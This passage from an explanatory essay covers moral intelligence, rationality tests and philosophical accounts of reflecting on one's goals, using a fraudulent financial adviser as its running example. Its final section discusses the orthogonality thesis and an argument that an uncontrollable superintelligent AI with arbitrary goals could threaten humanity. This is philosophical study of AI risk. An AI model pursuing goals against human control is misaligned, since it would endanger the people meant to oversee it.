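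Sternberg hopes to get around such differences with universal principles drawn from religious texts, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Hippocratic Oath and the moral intelligence of wise leaders. Fair and Fasko object that he does not justify his selection. Relying on the last source is also circular, since one would have to know what moral intelligence is before picking the leaders who have it.

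### Ability or character?

Even a perfectly scored test might measure willingness rather than ability. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine offering a very large reward for success. If the reward would produce the behaviour, the person already had the ability and lacked only a motive. By contrast, someone who is already trying hard at a matrix problem and cannot see the rule would not see it even if offered a million pounds.

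Honesty mostly doesn't count as an ability under this test. The adviser could tell her clients the truth, and would if she were paid enough. Hartshorne and May's tests had clear answers, but they measured what children chose to do. Honesty does draw on some abilities, such as realising that a statement can be literally true and still mislead, but the adviser has these too, and they make her better at deceiving people.

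Noticing harm is a better candidate for a kind of intelligence, at least when people are asked to look for it. Suppose a researcher shows people a recording of a family dinner and pays them for each sign they spot that somebody is being hurt. Some will miss the daughter who stops talking whenever her stepfather looks up, however much they want the money. The adviser would probably do well, since she can predict which of her victims will be too ashamed to complain.

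Her score might fall if the researcher only asked people to describe the dinner. What people notice without prompting depends partly on what they care about, so a low score could mean either that they did not see the harm or that it did not interest them. A researcher could compare results from the two versions. People who find the harm when asked but never mention it otherwise would seem to lack concern, or the habit of looking, rather than the ability to see it.

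Among Tanner and Christen's competences, moral sensitivity and problem solving look most like abilities. Commitment is willingness, and a moral compass is a set of standards, which may be good or bad. Resoluteness combines motive and ability. A clerk who drafts a letter to the regulator but doesn't send it might do so if someone guaranteed his job, so his problem is motive. A father who sincerely wants to stop shouting at his children but keeps failing may lack self-control that no reward could supply. Tanner and Christen stress that self-regulation depends partly on processes outside conscious control.

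Sternberg concedes that nobody has fully validated a measure of moral intelligence, and he is unsure that anyone will soon. Fair and Fasko point to a recent measure of practical wisdom, an idea from Aristotle that includes a commitment to living a morally good life. They say that someone who reads people well in order to cheat them lacks it. By that standard, the adviser lacks practical wisdom because of what she wants, not because of anything she is unable to do.

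### How widely to use the word

Some of this disagreement is about the word "intelligence". In *Intelligence Socialism*, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese argues for applying it to every skill, meaning any area of learned expertise. She calls the opposing view, which favours mathematics over carpentry or football, "elitism". She argues that behaviour is intelligent if it serves a goal, adjusts to new circumstances and improves with experience, and that skilled behaviour of every kind does this. Factory workers who had rolled more than ten million cigars over seven years were still getting faster. Dick Fosbury could not clear the qualifying height for school high-jump competitions in 1963, so he worked out a way of going over the bar backwards, and won at the Olympics five years later.

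By Pavese's standard, skill at comforting the bereaved, settling a quarrel or committing fraud is intelligent, because she judges behaviour by the agent's own goals. Moral intelligence then exists in the sense that some skills are useful for doing good, but so does criminal intelligence, since other skills are useful for crime. Pavese points out that her view is compatible with a single general intelligence at work in every skill, so neither kind need be separate from it.

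She denies that the dispute is merely verbal. She argues that all skills show the same flexibility and that similar effects have similar causes, so the wider use of the word refers to a real category. This inference is risky because quite different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of performance, as the competing explanations of g show.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich would reserve the word "intelligence" for the mental abilities that intelligence tests measure. By this definition, there is no moral intelligence, because the standard tests contain no moral factor, and the adviser is an intelligent person with something else wrong with her. The advantage is that everyone knows what a claim about intelligence refers to. An anonymous reviewer of Fair and Fasko's article complained that the definition is "atheoretical" because it doesn't explain what intelligence is or how it works.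 The definition would also let test publishers create a moral intelligence by adding a subtest.

Fair and Fasko shift attention to what they call "mindware", the rules and habits of thought that people can learn. They retell the case of Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who swore at a staff member when she tried to search his bag. It held photographs of his grandmother, and he assumed she would take them. Other young men in his discussion group pointed out that she was following the rules on contraband and had given him no reason to expect the worst. Mac had misjudged another person. Teaching could correct that mistake, but an IQ test would not have detected it. The remedy would help only someone willing to use it, and calling it "moral intelligence" would fit Pavese's usage but not Stanovich's.

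## Intelligence and rationality: the reflective mind

Stanovich thinks IQ tests leave out an important part of thinking, which he calls rationality. He keeps the word "intelligence" narrow because he thinks calling rationality another intelligence would only add to the prestige of IQ. Stanovich and West (2014) describe two sides of rationality in *What intelligence tests miss*. Instrumental rationality is taking the action that best serves one's goals, and epistemic rationality is holding beliefs that fit the evidence.

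One of the adviser's clients might be a retired engineer with an IQ as high as hers, who gave her his savings because the name of her firm sounded familiar. Stanovich would call him intelligent but, in this decision, irrational.

### A three-part model of the mind

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast, automatic Type 1 processes and slower Type 2 processes. Evans and Stanovich (2013) define Type 2 processes by their heavy use of working memory and their role in hypothetical thinking. They favor the view that Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which stands unless Type 2 reasoning intervenes.

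Stanovich (2011), in *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, further divides Type 2 thinking into noticing that a problem needs thought and being able to do the thinking. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball?

For many people, "ten cents" comes to mind at once. In Stanovich's model, this answer comes from the autonomous mind, a set of processes that run whenever they are triggered. The reflective mind detects the need to interrupt this response and start simulating alternatives. The algorithmic mind keeps the simulation going and holds off the first answer while the person tests it. A ten-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20, which is too much, while a five-cent ball would make the bat $1.05 and give the correct total of $1.10.

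During this process, the person has to keep an imagined situation separate from what they believe is true, which Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) classifies the tendency to start decoupling as a disposition and the ability to sustain it as a capacity.

Stanovich's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, in Scientific American, discusses a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque that separates the two more clearly. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

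More than 80 per cent of people choose "cannot be determined", but the answer is yes. Anne is either married or unmarried. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

People aren't told whether Anne is married, so "cannot be determined" feels right, and most choose it without considering the two cases. Most can work through both when told to consider every possibility, or when "cannot be determined" is not an option. In Stanovich's model, the usual mistake therefore arises at the reflective level. Losing track partway through the two cases would be an algorithmic mistake.

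This is good evidence that people don't always use an ability they have. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from prompting them to think, because removing the third option also makes the puzzle easier by revealing that the answer must be yes or no.

Not everyone starts with a wrong answer and then corrects it, either. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, cite work by Valerie Thompson and others in which people of higher ability were more likely to get reasoning problems right intuitively. These people may have practised the rules until using them became automatic. Amtiani (2021), in *Did Social Interactions Shape the Reflective Mind*, mentions experiments suggesting that logical reasoning may involve only one kind of process.

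### What people can do and what they tend to do

In *Individual Differences in Reasoning and the Algorithmic/Intentional Level Distinction in Cognitive Science*, Stanovich (2008) concludes from this model that IQ tests mostly detect differences at the algorithmic level. The examiner explains exactly what to do, and the questions contain no tempting wrong answer that the test-taker has to resist, so the score measures how well people perform when they know what the task requires.

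Rationality also depends on what people typically do without instructions, such as whether they look for evidence before making up their minds. Psychologists test this by leaving a task partly ambiguous. In one famous problem, Linda is deeply concerned about discrimination and has taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A student who could state this rule of probability in an exam may not think to use it here.

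Researchers also ask people about their habits of thought. The scale that Stanovich and Toplak recommend has 13 statements about actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider other views and revise one's own. People rate how much they agree with each statement, and agreeing with one such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers their score. An earlier, 30-item version predicted performance on 17 of 20 tests of rational thinking, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

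Wording can distort the results of such questionnaires. Earlier versions asked whether people should revise their "beliefs" when they meet contrary evidence. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that religious people thought of their faith, while secular people thought of something like preferring Pepsi to Coke. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief weakened from −.42 to −.20.

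### Three ways to test rationality

The bat-and-ball problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each question has a quick answer that is wrong, and many students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT gave those answers. The test is supposed to measure whether people stop to check, but *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, published in 2026, reports a correlation of .62 between a seven-question version and a short intelligence test, or 38 per cent of shared variance. *Is it cognitive effort you measure* reports that right answers can come as quickly as wrong ones, so a high score may reflect ability rather than effort.

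Tests of myside bias measure whether people favour their own side when they judge evidence. West and Stanovich told one group of Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. In this group, 78.4 per cent thought the United States should ban the car's sale, and 73.7 per cent thought it should ban the car from American streets. A second group read the same facts about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and considered a ban in Germany. Only 51.4 per cent supported banning its sale there, and 39.2 per cent supported banning people from driving it.

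Each person answered about only one car, so the experiment can measure bias in a group but not in an individual. Researchers can still check whether the gap is smaller among people with higher IQs. According to Stanovich and West, myside bias is almost independent of intelligence among university students.

That may be weaker evidence for a separate kind of thinking than it sounds, because a narrow range of ability could have reduced the correlation, as with the dental students. Stanovich and Toplak also report that people who show a lot of myside bias on one topic do not tend to show a lot on another, so there may be no stable trait for IQ to predict.

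Even the open-mindedness scale fails to predict myside bias, although avoiding that bias is central to what open-mindedness means. Stanovich and Toplak call this finding "disconcerting". They contrast myside bias with belief bias, in which ordinary knowledge interferes with logic. For example, people may accept the argument that living things need water, roses need water, and so roses are living things, because the conclusion is true even though it does not follow. Open-minded people are better at spotting this error, perhaps because it doesn't involve a political or moral conviction, which is much harder to set aside than a belief about roses.

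The broadest test is the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART, which Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published in 2016. Its 20 subtests cover areas such as probability, scientific reasoning, financial knowledge and overconfidence. Supplementary questionnaires on thinking dispositions do not count towards the main score.

A problem that Stanovich has used elsewhere illustrates the kind of reasoning involved. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A test for it detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. The task is to estimate how likely it is that someone chosen at random who tests positive has the disease. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the probability is one in 51, or about 2 per cent. The most common answer is 95 per cent.

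In another problem, 200 patients improve after a treatment and 75 do not. Without the treatment, 50 improve and 15 do not. The improvement rate is lower with the treatment (73 per cent) than without it (77 per cent), but most people conclude that the treatment works.

A third problem shows four cards, marked A, K, 8 and 5, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they would have to turn over to check the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. About half choose A and 8. The right choice is A and 5, because a vowel behind the 5 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 8 could.

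In an interview with the blogger Jamie Hale (2016), Stanovich said that the CART was a demonstration of concept, not a finished test. Its content may also be narrower than its 20 subtests suggest. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), a reader's summary of the book on the CART, gives a correlation of .88 between the full test and a short version containing only probability, statistics and scientific reasoning.

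### Is rationality separate from g?

Stanovich's early results suggested that rationality and intelligence are only weakly related. The Scientific American article reports a correlation of .20 to .30 between IQ and resisting quick wrong answers, and of .25 to .35 between IQ and having the right mindware, such as a grasp of probability. Even at .35, IQ accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variance in mindware.

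Total scores on the CART, by contrast, correlated at .695 with a short ability test of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. Ritchie (2017), reviewing the book that introduced the CART, argued that the book's own data refuted the claim that IQ tests ignore rationality. A correlation of .695 means that the two tests share about 48 per cent of their variance, not the "over two thirds" that Ritchie gives at one point. He expects a fuller intelligence test to show an even closer relation, which is plausible because the short test was entirely verbal.

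The small correlations and the large one are compatible. Suppose each of 20 subtests correlates at .34 with IQ and at .20 with every other subtest. With all scores in standard deviations, the correlation between IQ and the total is

(20 × .34) ÷ √(20 + 20 × 19 × .20) = 6.8 ÷ 9.8 = .69

The second figure, .20, is invented for illustration, but the principle is general. Much of what affects a score on one subtest does not affect the others, and these influences partly cancel out in the total. The engineer's IQ may therefore predict poorly whether he will fall for any one trick, but predict fairly well how many he will fall for out of 20.

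Ritchie also complains that the authors did not test whether the CART predicts anything important that IQ does not. Without such evidence, he warns, psychologists may commit the "jangle fallacy", assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who did worse on a different test, of decision-making skills, had more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. This supports measuring decision-making separately from intelligence, but it doesn't show that the CART predicts anything that IQ does not.

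Burgoyne and colleagues tested the separation directly. They gave ten ability tests to 331 adults aged 18 to 35. Three tests measured fluid intelligence, three measured working memory, and four measured attention control, the ability to keep to a goal and suppress automatic responses. In one attention test, people named the ink colour of a word such as "RED" printed in blue. The participants also took four rationality tests, which used problems like Linda's, card problems, medical and similar problems about base rates (how common something is), and problems that set a base rate against a stereotype.

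On the medical problems, people who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the correct ones. The researchers thought some questions might be confusing because the wording left out the rate of false positives or gave it in an odd form. They dropped this test from the main analysis but acknowledged that the result could also be evidence against a single ability called rationality.

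They then estimated a factor for general intelligence and one for rationality. Because each factor reflects only what several tests have in common, most measurement error drops out. The two factors correlated at .54, so they shared 29 per cent of their variance. A model in which the two factors were identical fitted the data significantly worse.

Another model let one general factor affect all the tests and added a second factor for the three remaining rationality tests. If those tests correlated only because of g, they would have had no substantial loadings on the second factor. In fact each loaded more highly on it than on the general one:

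| Test | Loading on general factor | Loading on rationality factor |
|---|---|---|
| Linda-type problems | .45 | .73 |
| Base rates and stereotypes | .31 | .48 |
| Card problems | .20 | .27 |

Something besides g therefore connects these tests, but "rationality" may be too broad a name for it. The rationality factor accounts for 53 per cent of the variance in the Linda-type problems but only 7 per cent in the card problems. Card scores averaged just 0.74 out of 10, which left little room for them to correlate with anything. The two tests with higher loadings both require people to ignore an appealing description of a person, so the factor may largely reflect skill at that kind of question.

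Ignoring the description can also be wrong. One question concerns Kurt, who works on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, in a group with about 332 farmhouse residents for every condo resident. The answer scored as correct is that he lives in a farmhouse. But if the description is about 300 times as likely to fit a condo resident as a farmhouse resident, the odds are nearly even.

Burgoyne and colleagues found that attention control explained part of the overlap between rationality and intelligence. Rationality correlated at .56 with fluid intelligence, but at .32 after they adjusted for attention control. Its correlation with working memory fell from .44 to .10, which was not reliably different from zero. Resisting a tempting answer thus depends partly on an ability that ordinary cognitive tests can measure. Stanovich can accept this, since he assigns such control to the algorithmic mind.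 He still needs to show that the remainder comes from the reflective mind, and the study did not measure thinking dispositions.

Other research gives a mixed answer. In a 2008 study by West, Toplak and Stanovich, which Burgoyne and colleagues cite, dispositions explained only 3 per cent of the variance in rational thinking beyond that predicted by scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. A 2016 study by Simon Jackson and others was more promising. It measured how much evidence people wanted before committing to an answer, and how readily their confidence grew. Together with fluid intelligence, these two measures fully explained why scores on different reasoning tests correlated. Wanting more evidence before answering is close to what Stanovich means by a reflective mind, and measuring it through behaviour avoids relying on people's descriptions of themselves.

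Psychologists disagree about whether rationality is a single trait. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, which reviews the question, reports that some studies found one factor but several found more than one. Nearly all of these studies used some unreliable tests and covered only a few of the known biases.

The makers of the CART still defend the distinction. In *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019), they argue that intelligence and rationality correlate imperfectly because they occupy different places in a model of the mind. Stanovich and Toplak describe intelligence as one component of rationality, alongside thinking dispositions. If so, a high correlation is expected and does not refute them. But this position is more modest than the claim that IQ tests miss rationality, since a component that predicts nearly half the variance in rationality is a large one. The distinction between having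 an ability and using it holds. There is evidence that people differ, independently of g, in how they use their ability, but it is much weaker than Stanovich's early figures implied.

### Could a selfish person get full marks?

The adviser could do very well on all these tests. She remembers the base rate, looks for a control group and turns over the right cards. Answering these questions correctly does not require caring about anyone. Other tests involve making choices, but the scores depend on whether the choices are consistent and serve the person's goals, whatever those goals are. Someone who wanted only to enrich herself, and pursued that patiently and consistently, could get top marks.

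*Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* points out that earlier studies of bias concentrated on cognitive abilities and thinking dispositions and did not examine people's values.

Myside bias is the closest of these measures to ethics, because fairness includes applying the same rule to one's own country and to others. Stanovich and Toplak also connect the ability to detach from one's own viewpoint with even-handedness and the rejection of nepotism. But the car experiment measures only the gap between two sets of answers, so a group that cared nothing about road deaths and would ban neither car would show no more bias than a group that would ban both to save lives.

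A firm moral commitment can lower a person's score for open-mindedness. The scale deducts points for agreeing that some opinions are too important to abandon, no matter how good the case against them is. A woman thinking of her opposition to slavery may well agree and lose points, while the adviser, who has no such convictions, loses none. Stanovich and Toplak have some sympathy with the idea that open-mindedness is a moral virtue, but they doubt that existing scales measure that virtue, mainly because the scales don't predict myside bias.

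Rational thinking can still help someone who already cares about others. A doctor who forgets the base rate may frighten dozens of healthy patients for every sick one she finds. *Intelligence and Moral Development* argues that thinking processes contribute to moral development insofar as they lead to better answers about ethics. The tests described here don't ask about ethics, so they provide little evidence on whether rational thinking leads to such answers, and tests of moral reasoning are needed to find out.

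Stanovich's theory does allow for evaluating one's own desires, and he proposes a "master rationality motive", the desire to act for good reasons. The open-mindedness scale includes a statement about this motive: "I like to think that my actions are motivated by sound reasons." The adviser could sincerely agree with it, because she wants her clients' money and fraud is an effective way to get it.

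## What reflection on one's own goals consists of

Given that the adviser wants her clients' money, she has sound reasons for nearly everything she does. Goal reflection would mean asking whether the money, or whatever she wants it for, is worth pursuing in the first place. People use the phrase loosely for several activities, which in her case might go like this:

1. Choosing means. She works out which clients are least likely to check their statements.
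2. Noticing a conflict. She wants to be rich and also to watch her daughter grow up, and she realises that she cannot do the second from prison.
3. Judging one goal by others. She planned to retire at 50 so that she could relax, sees that the fraud this requires will never let her relax, and gives up the plan.
4. Questioning a final goal, something she pursues for its own sake. She asks whether her own comfort, whatever it costs other people, is worth living for.
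5. Revising it. She comes to want her clients to be secure as well.
6. Acting on the revision. She stops stealing and starts to pay the money back.

Instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goals one has, can deal with the conflict as well as the choice of means. It might even end the fraud. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. Suppose the adviser values getting away with the fraud at 100, prison at −300 and stopping now at 30. If she has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, carrying on is worth

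(.8 × 100) + (.2 × −300) = 20

She should therefore stop. The calculation leaves out her clients' losses and takes the value of 100 for a successful fraud as given.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given, from general intelligence, which can also reflect on the goal and revise it. They quote Olav Vassend, who finds it puzzling that decision theorists have neglected changes in what a person values, since the formal theory does not rule them out. In one of their own examples, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. But the adult may have wanted the child to be happy all along, in which case she has judged the goal of winning by another goal and has not questioned a final goal.

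Revising a goal can be purely instrumental too. If greedy people were more likely to get caught, the adviser might have a selfish reason to make herself less greedy. Whether a final goal is worth having is harder to reduce to a question about means, and philosophers disagree about whether reason can answer it.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses "cleverness" for the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live, requires both cleverness and virtue. "Virtue makes us aim at the right mark", he writes, and practical wisdom makes us take the right means.

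A clever bad man, such as the adviser, can calculate correctly and get what he wants. Aristotle says that this man has still brought a great evil on himself, so he has deliberated well only in relation to his particular end.

The point is partly a matter of definition, because Aristotle doesn't call anyone with bad ends practically wise. But he also claims that reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and that wickedness deceives people about that premise. If he is right, the adviser is mistaken about what is best, and more cleverness would not correct her. Reflection might not either, since she would be examining her love of comfort with the same distorted view of what is good.

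She does say that fraud is wrong. But Aristotle remarks that young men can talk about philosophy in the proper language without conviction, and he could say the same of her. This is hard to check, because a person who cannot see what is good might say and do exactly the same things as a person who sees it but doesn't care.

Virtue in turn depends on practical wisdom. Aristotle thinks children can be brave or fair by nature, but that these qualities are harmful unless guided by reason, just as a strong body moving without sight may fall heavily. Practical wisdom also takes experience of particular cases, which is why a boy can be a good mathematician but not practically wise. Aristotle describes something close to a separate kind of intelligence, but one that requires good character.

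### Whether reason can condemn a final goal

David Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that a final goal cannot be mistaken. Only things that represent the world, such as beliefs, can be true or false. A passion, his word for a desire or emotion, represents nothing, so reason cannot contradict it. He writes that his being angry no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

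Hume holds that reason can find fault with the beliefs that accompany a passion, as when someone hopes for or fears a thing that doesn't exist, or chooses means that won't work. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will lose the longing when he learns that it isn't. Without such an error, Hume says, it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger. It is also not contrary to reason to accept one's own total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, so his view doesn't favor selfishness over kindness.

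Hume can still explain why people seem to examine their goals. Some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. If the adviser lay awake wondering whether her comfort was worth all this, a calm desire, perhaps an old wish to be a decent person, would be opposing her greed. For Hume, she can use reason only to correct her beliefs and find means to her ends, and anything more has to come from her desires.

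The British philosopher Derek Parfit tested this view by imagining a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one on Wednesday, even though he knows how much it will hurt and that he will be the one in pain. Hume could find no false belief or badly chosen means behind this preference, yet it looks irrational. If it is, at least some final preferences can be irrational in themselves.

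The case depends largely on whether the man stays indifferent when Tuesday comes. The American philosopher Sharon Street, who has defended him, considers a version in which his preferences change at midnight and he regrets what he arranged. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, agrees that this complicates the case, because the man on Monday and the man on Tuesday are then effectively in conflict. A follower of Hume could blame the conflict without calling any single preference irrational. If the man stayed indifferent throughout Tuesday, he might not be in agony, since minding a sensation is arguably part of what makes it agony.

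Parfit's example is hardest for Hume when the man screams all through Tuesday and still thinks he chose sensibly. The only objection left is that the day of the week is no reason to discount a pain. Many people find that objection convincing, and some would extend it to the adviser, who discounts pain because it is somebody else's. But she can reply that whether a pain is hers makes an obvious difference to her life, and he can't say the same about the day it falls on. Parfit's example may show that arbitrary goals can be irrational, but it would take another argument to show that selfish goals are.

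### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes reflection in terms of desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire.

Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor has no wish to take the drug, so he doesn't want the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them. He calls a creature without any such volitions a "wanton". He thinks all nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults too.

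A wanton can be highly intelligent. Frankfurt's wanton addict may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never asks himself whether he wants his craving to determine what he does. An unwilling addict hates the craving and tries to resist it, but always fails. A willing addict is delighted with the craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade.

The adviser could resemble any of these addicts. She may never have asked herself whether she wants to act on her greed. She may hate it and give in every time, or she may have thought it over and approved of it. Her IQ and her thefts could be the same in all three cases, so neither would show whether she had reflected. For Frankfurt, instrumental intelligence is no longer enough once she has to decide which of her own desires she wants to act on.

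Taking sides need not be moral, or even thoughtful. In a footnote, Frankfurt says that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, and that there is no essential restriction on the basis for forming them. A woman who wants to be ruled by ambition because it sounds glamorous is not a wanton, but she has hardly examined whether ambition is worth having.

Stanovich applies Frankfurt's idea to differences between people. In *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* he describes a smoker, John, who prefers to smoke but would prefer to prefer not to. Stanovich calls agreement between these two levels of preference "rational integration", a term he takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. John may try to achieve it by joining a programme to give up smoking, but the struggle can make his choices less consistent in the meantime. Stanovich suggests this is one reason people are often less rational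 than bees, if rationality means only having consistent preferences.

*Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) separates the ability to form a second-order preference from the motive to criticise one's desires. The ability depends on cognitive decoupling, since John has to imagine wanting something different from what he wants now. The paper suggests that the motive helps explain why some people seek rational integration more than others. If this is right, a very capable person might rarely examine her goals because she has little desire to. The paper cites preliminary research suggesting that the motive can be measured, but this does not show that the motive predicts whether people revise their goals.

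It is also unclear what makes a goal good. Stanovich told Visser, in *Interview with Keith Stanovich*, that being rational includes "adopting appropriate goals". But rational integration requires only that a person's preferences agree with one another, so John could achieve it by no longer minding that he smokes.

Adding more levels does not help much. John can ask whether he endorses his wish to be a non-smoker, then whether he endorses that endorsement, and so on. Frankfurt thinks a wholehearted commitment ends the series because the person has decided that no further question remains. But people can be wholehearted about terrible things. Stanovich prefers the philosopher Otto Neurath's picture of sailors repairing a boat at sea, who stand on some planks while they replace others, though he admits that a plank they are standing on might be rotten.

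### Kant and the coherent Caligula

Immanuel Kant thought that practical reason, the use of reason to decide what to do, itself yields moral requirements. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he asks whether a person could will that everyone act on the principle that person is acting on. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. The man needs the lender to believe his promise, but nobody would believe such promises if everyone in need made them falsely.

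The adviser's promises to her clients fail the same test. For Kant, then, instrumental intelligence is not enough even for choosing means, because reason rules out the fraud before she questions her final goals.

Müller and Cannon attribute to Kant the view that greater rationality or intelligence brings better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. The attribution is misleading if "intelligence" means what IQ tests measure, because Kant insisted that people need no science or philosophy to know how to be honest and good.

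The adviser can object that she wants other people to stay honest while she makes an exception of herself, and that there is no contradiction in wanting this. A Kantian then has to show that she cannot reasonably treat herself as an exception. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity, meaning her capacity to choose and pursue ends, and must therefore value it in others. Korsgaard supports the last step, which is the most disputed, by arguing that reasons are essentially public, so the adviser cannot treat her own needs as reasons while treating her clients' needs as mere facts about them. A follower of Hume will answer that she can, as long as she claims only that her needs are reasons for her.

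In *Morality as consistency in living*, an essay on Korsgaard's lectures, Gibbard (1999) raises the example of a perfectly consistent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, chooses effective means and has no goals that conflict with this one. He has also considered whether he wants to be like this, and he does.

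Street accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people, because in her view a person's reasons depend on what that person already values. She replies to those who find this repugnant that probably no actual human being has beliefs and values in such perfect harmony. She adds that his having such reasons might seem less shocking if people imagined him in full detail, as a creature very unlike themselves, and that other people would still have every reason to stop him. These replies make the conclusion easier to accept, but they do not show a mistake in his thinking.

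Aristotle would say that Caligula is mistaken about what is good, and Kant would say that he rejects a principle that binds every rational being. Both would deny that his reflection is complete. But counting reflection as complete only when it ends in morality ties the two together by definition. If complete reflection means questioning one's final goals with true beliefs and consistent values, Caligula has done it, and a merely selfish adviser could too.

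A reflective kind of intelligence would therefore be an ethical kind only if a further claim were true, for example that careful reflection tends to discover moral truths, or that people start with enough concern for others that reflection usually strengthens it. The second claim is about human psychology, and it could hold for nearly everyone even if a coherent Caligula is possible.

### From judgement to motive

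Suppose the adviser does reflect and sincerely concludes that the fraud is wrong. Moral internalists hold that this judgement must give her some motivation to stop, while moral externalists hold that it need not. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as sympathy or a general desire to do what is right. Since most people have such desires, externalists can explain why moral judgements usually affect what people do.

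Hume and Kant both thought that morality moves people to act. Hume argued that reason alone cannot do this, and concluded that moral judgements do not come from reason alone. Kant thought they do come from reason, and concluded that reason can move people by itself. An externalist holds that someone can discover what is right without being motivated to do it, and so can agree with Hume that reason does not motivate and with Kant that it discovers what is right.

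Even if internalism is true, the adviser's motivation may be too weak to change her conduct. Müller and Cannon describe moral insight without moral motivation as weakness of will, but weak-willed people, such as the unwilling addict, usually feel some pull towards the right act and give in to a stronger desire. Internalists can easily explain such people, but they have trouble explaining someone who makes the moral judgement and feels no pull at all.

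Internalists can deny that such a person's judgement is sincere, but they need evidence besides the lack of motivation, or no example could count against them. Philosophers have looked for such examples among people with psychopathy. Severe depression may provide others. A depressed woman may still believe she ought to visit her sick mother but feel no inclination to get out of bed. Some internalists therefore claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are thinking rationally. This allows for the depressed woman, but it also allows for the adviser, unless someone can show that the adviser's indifference is not a failure of rationality.

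## Must general intelligence include ethical reflection?

Caligula need not be especially clever, but philosophers who write about artificial intelligence ask whether a mind could outperform people at nearly everything, including moral philosophy, and still keep a final goal as bad as his.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. If it is right, a highly intelligent AI need not have moral goals. It might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

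The exceptions Bostrom allows are minor. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By "intelligence" he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He can therefore leave open whether Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, is irrational, since the man could still be very good at planning.

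In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an alien who pays a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. The example shows that ordinary planning can serve a very odd goal, but not that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake, because the people want the money.

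### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon examine an argument that uses the orthogonality thesis to show that AI could wipe out humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it. (They call this the singularity claim.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. Superintelligent AI therefore threatens the survival of humanity.

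They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and this requires general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. If the premises are about different abilities, the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would be true of only one part of a superintelligent mind.

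A small table sets out which claims fit together. The question marks are theirs:

| | Orthogonality thesis | Existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

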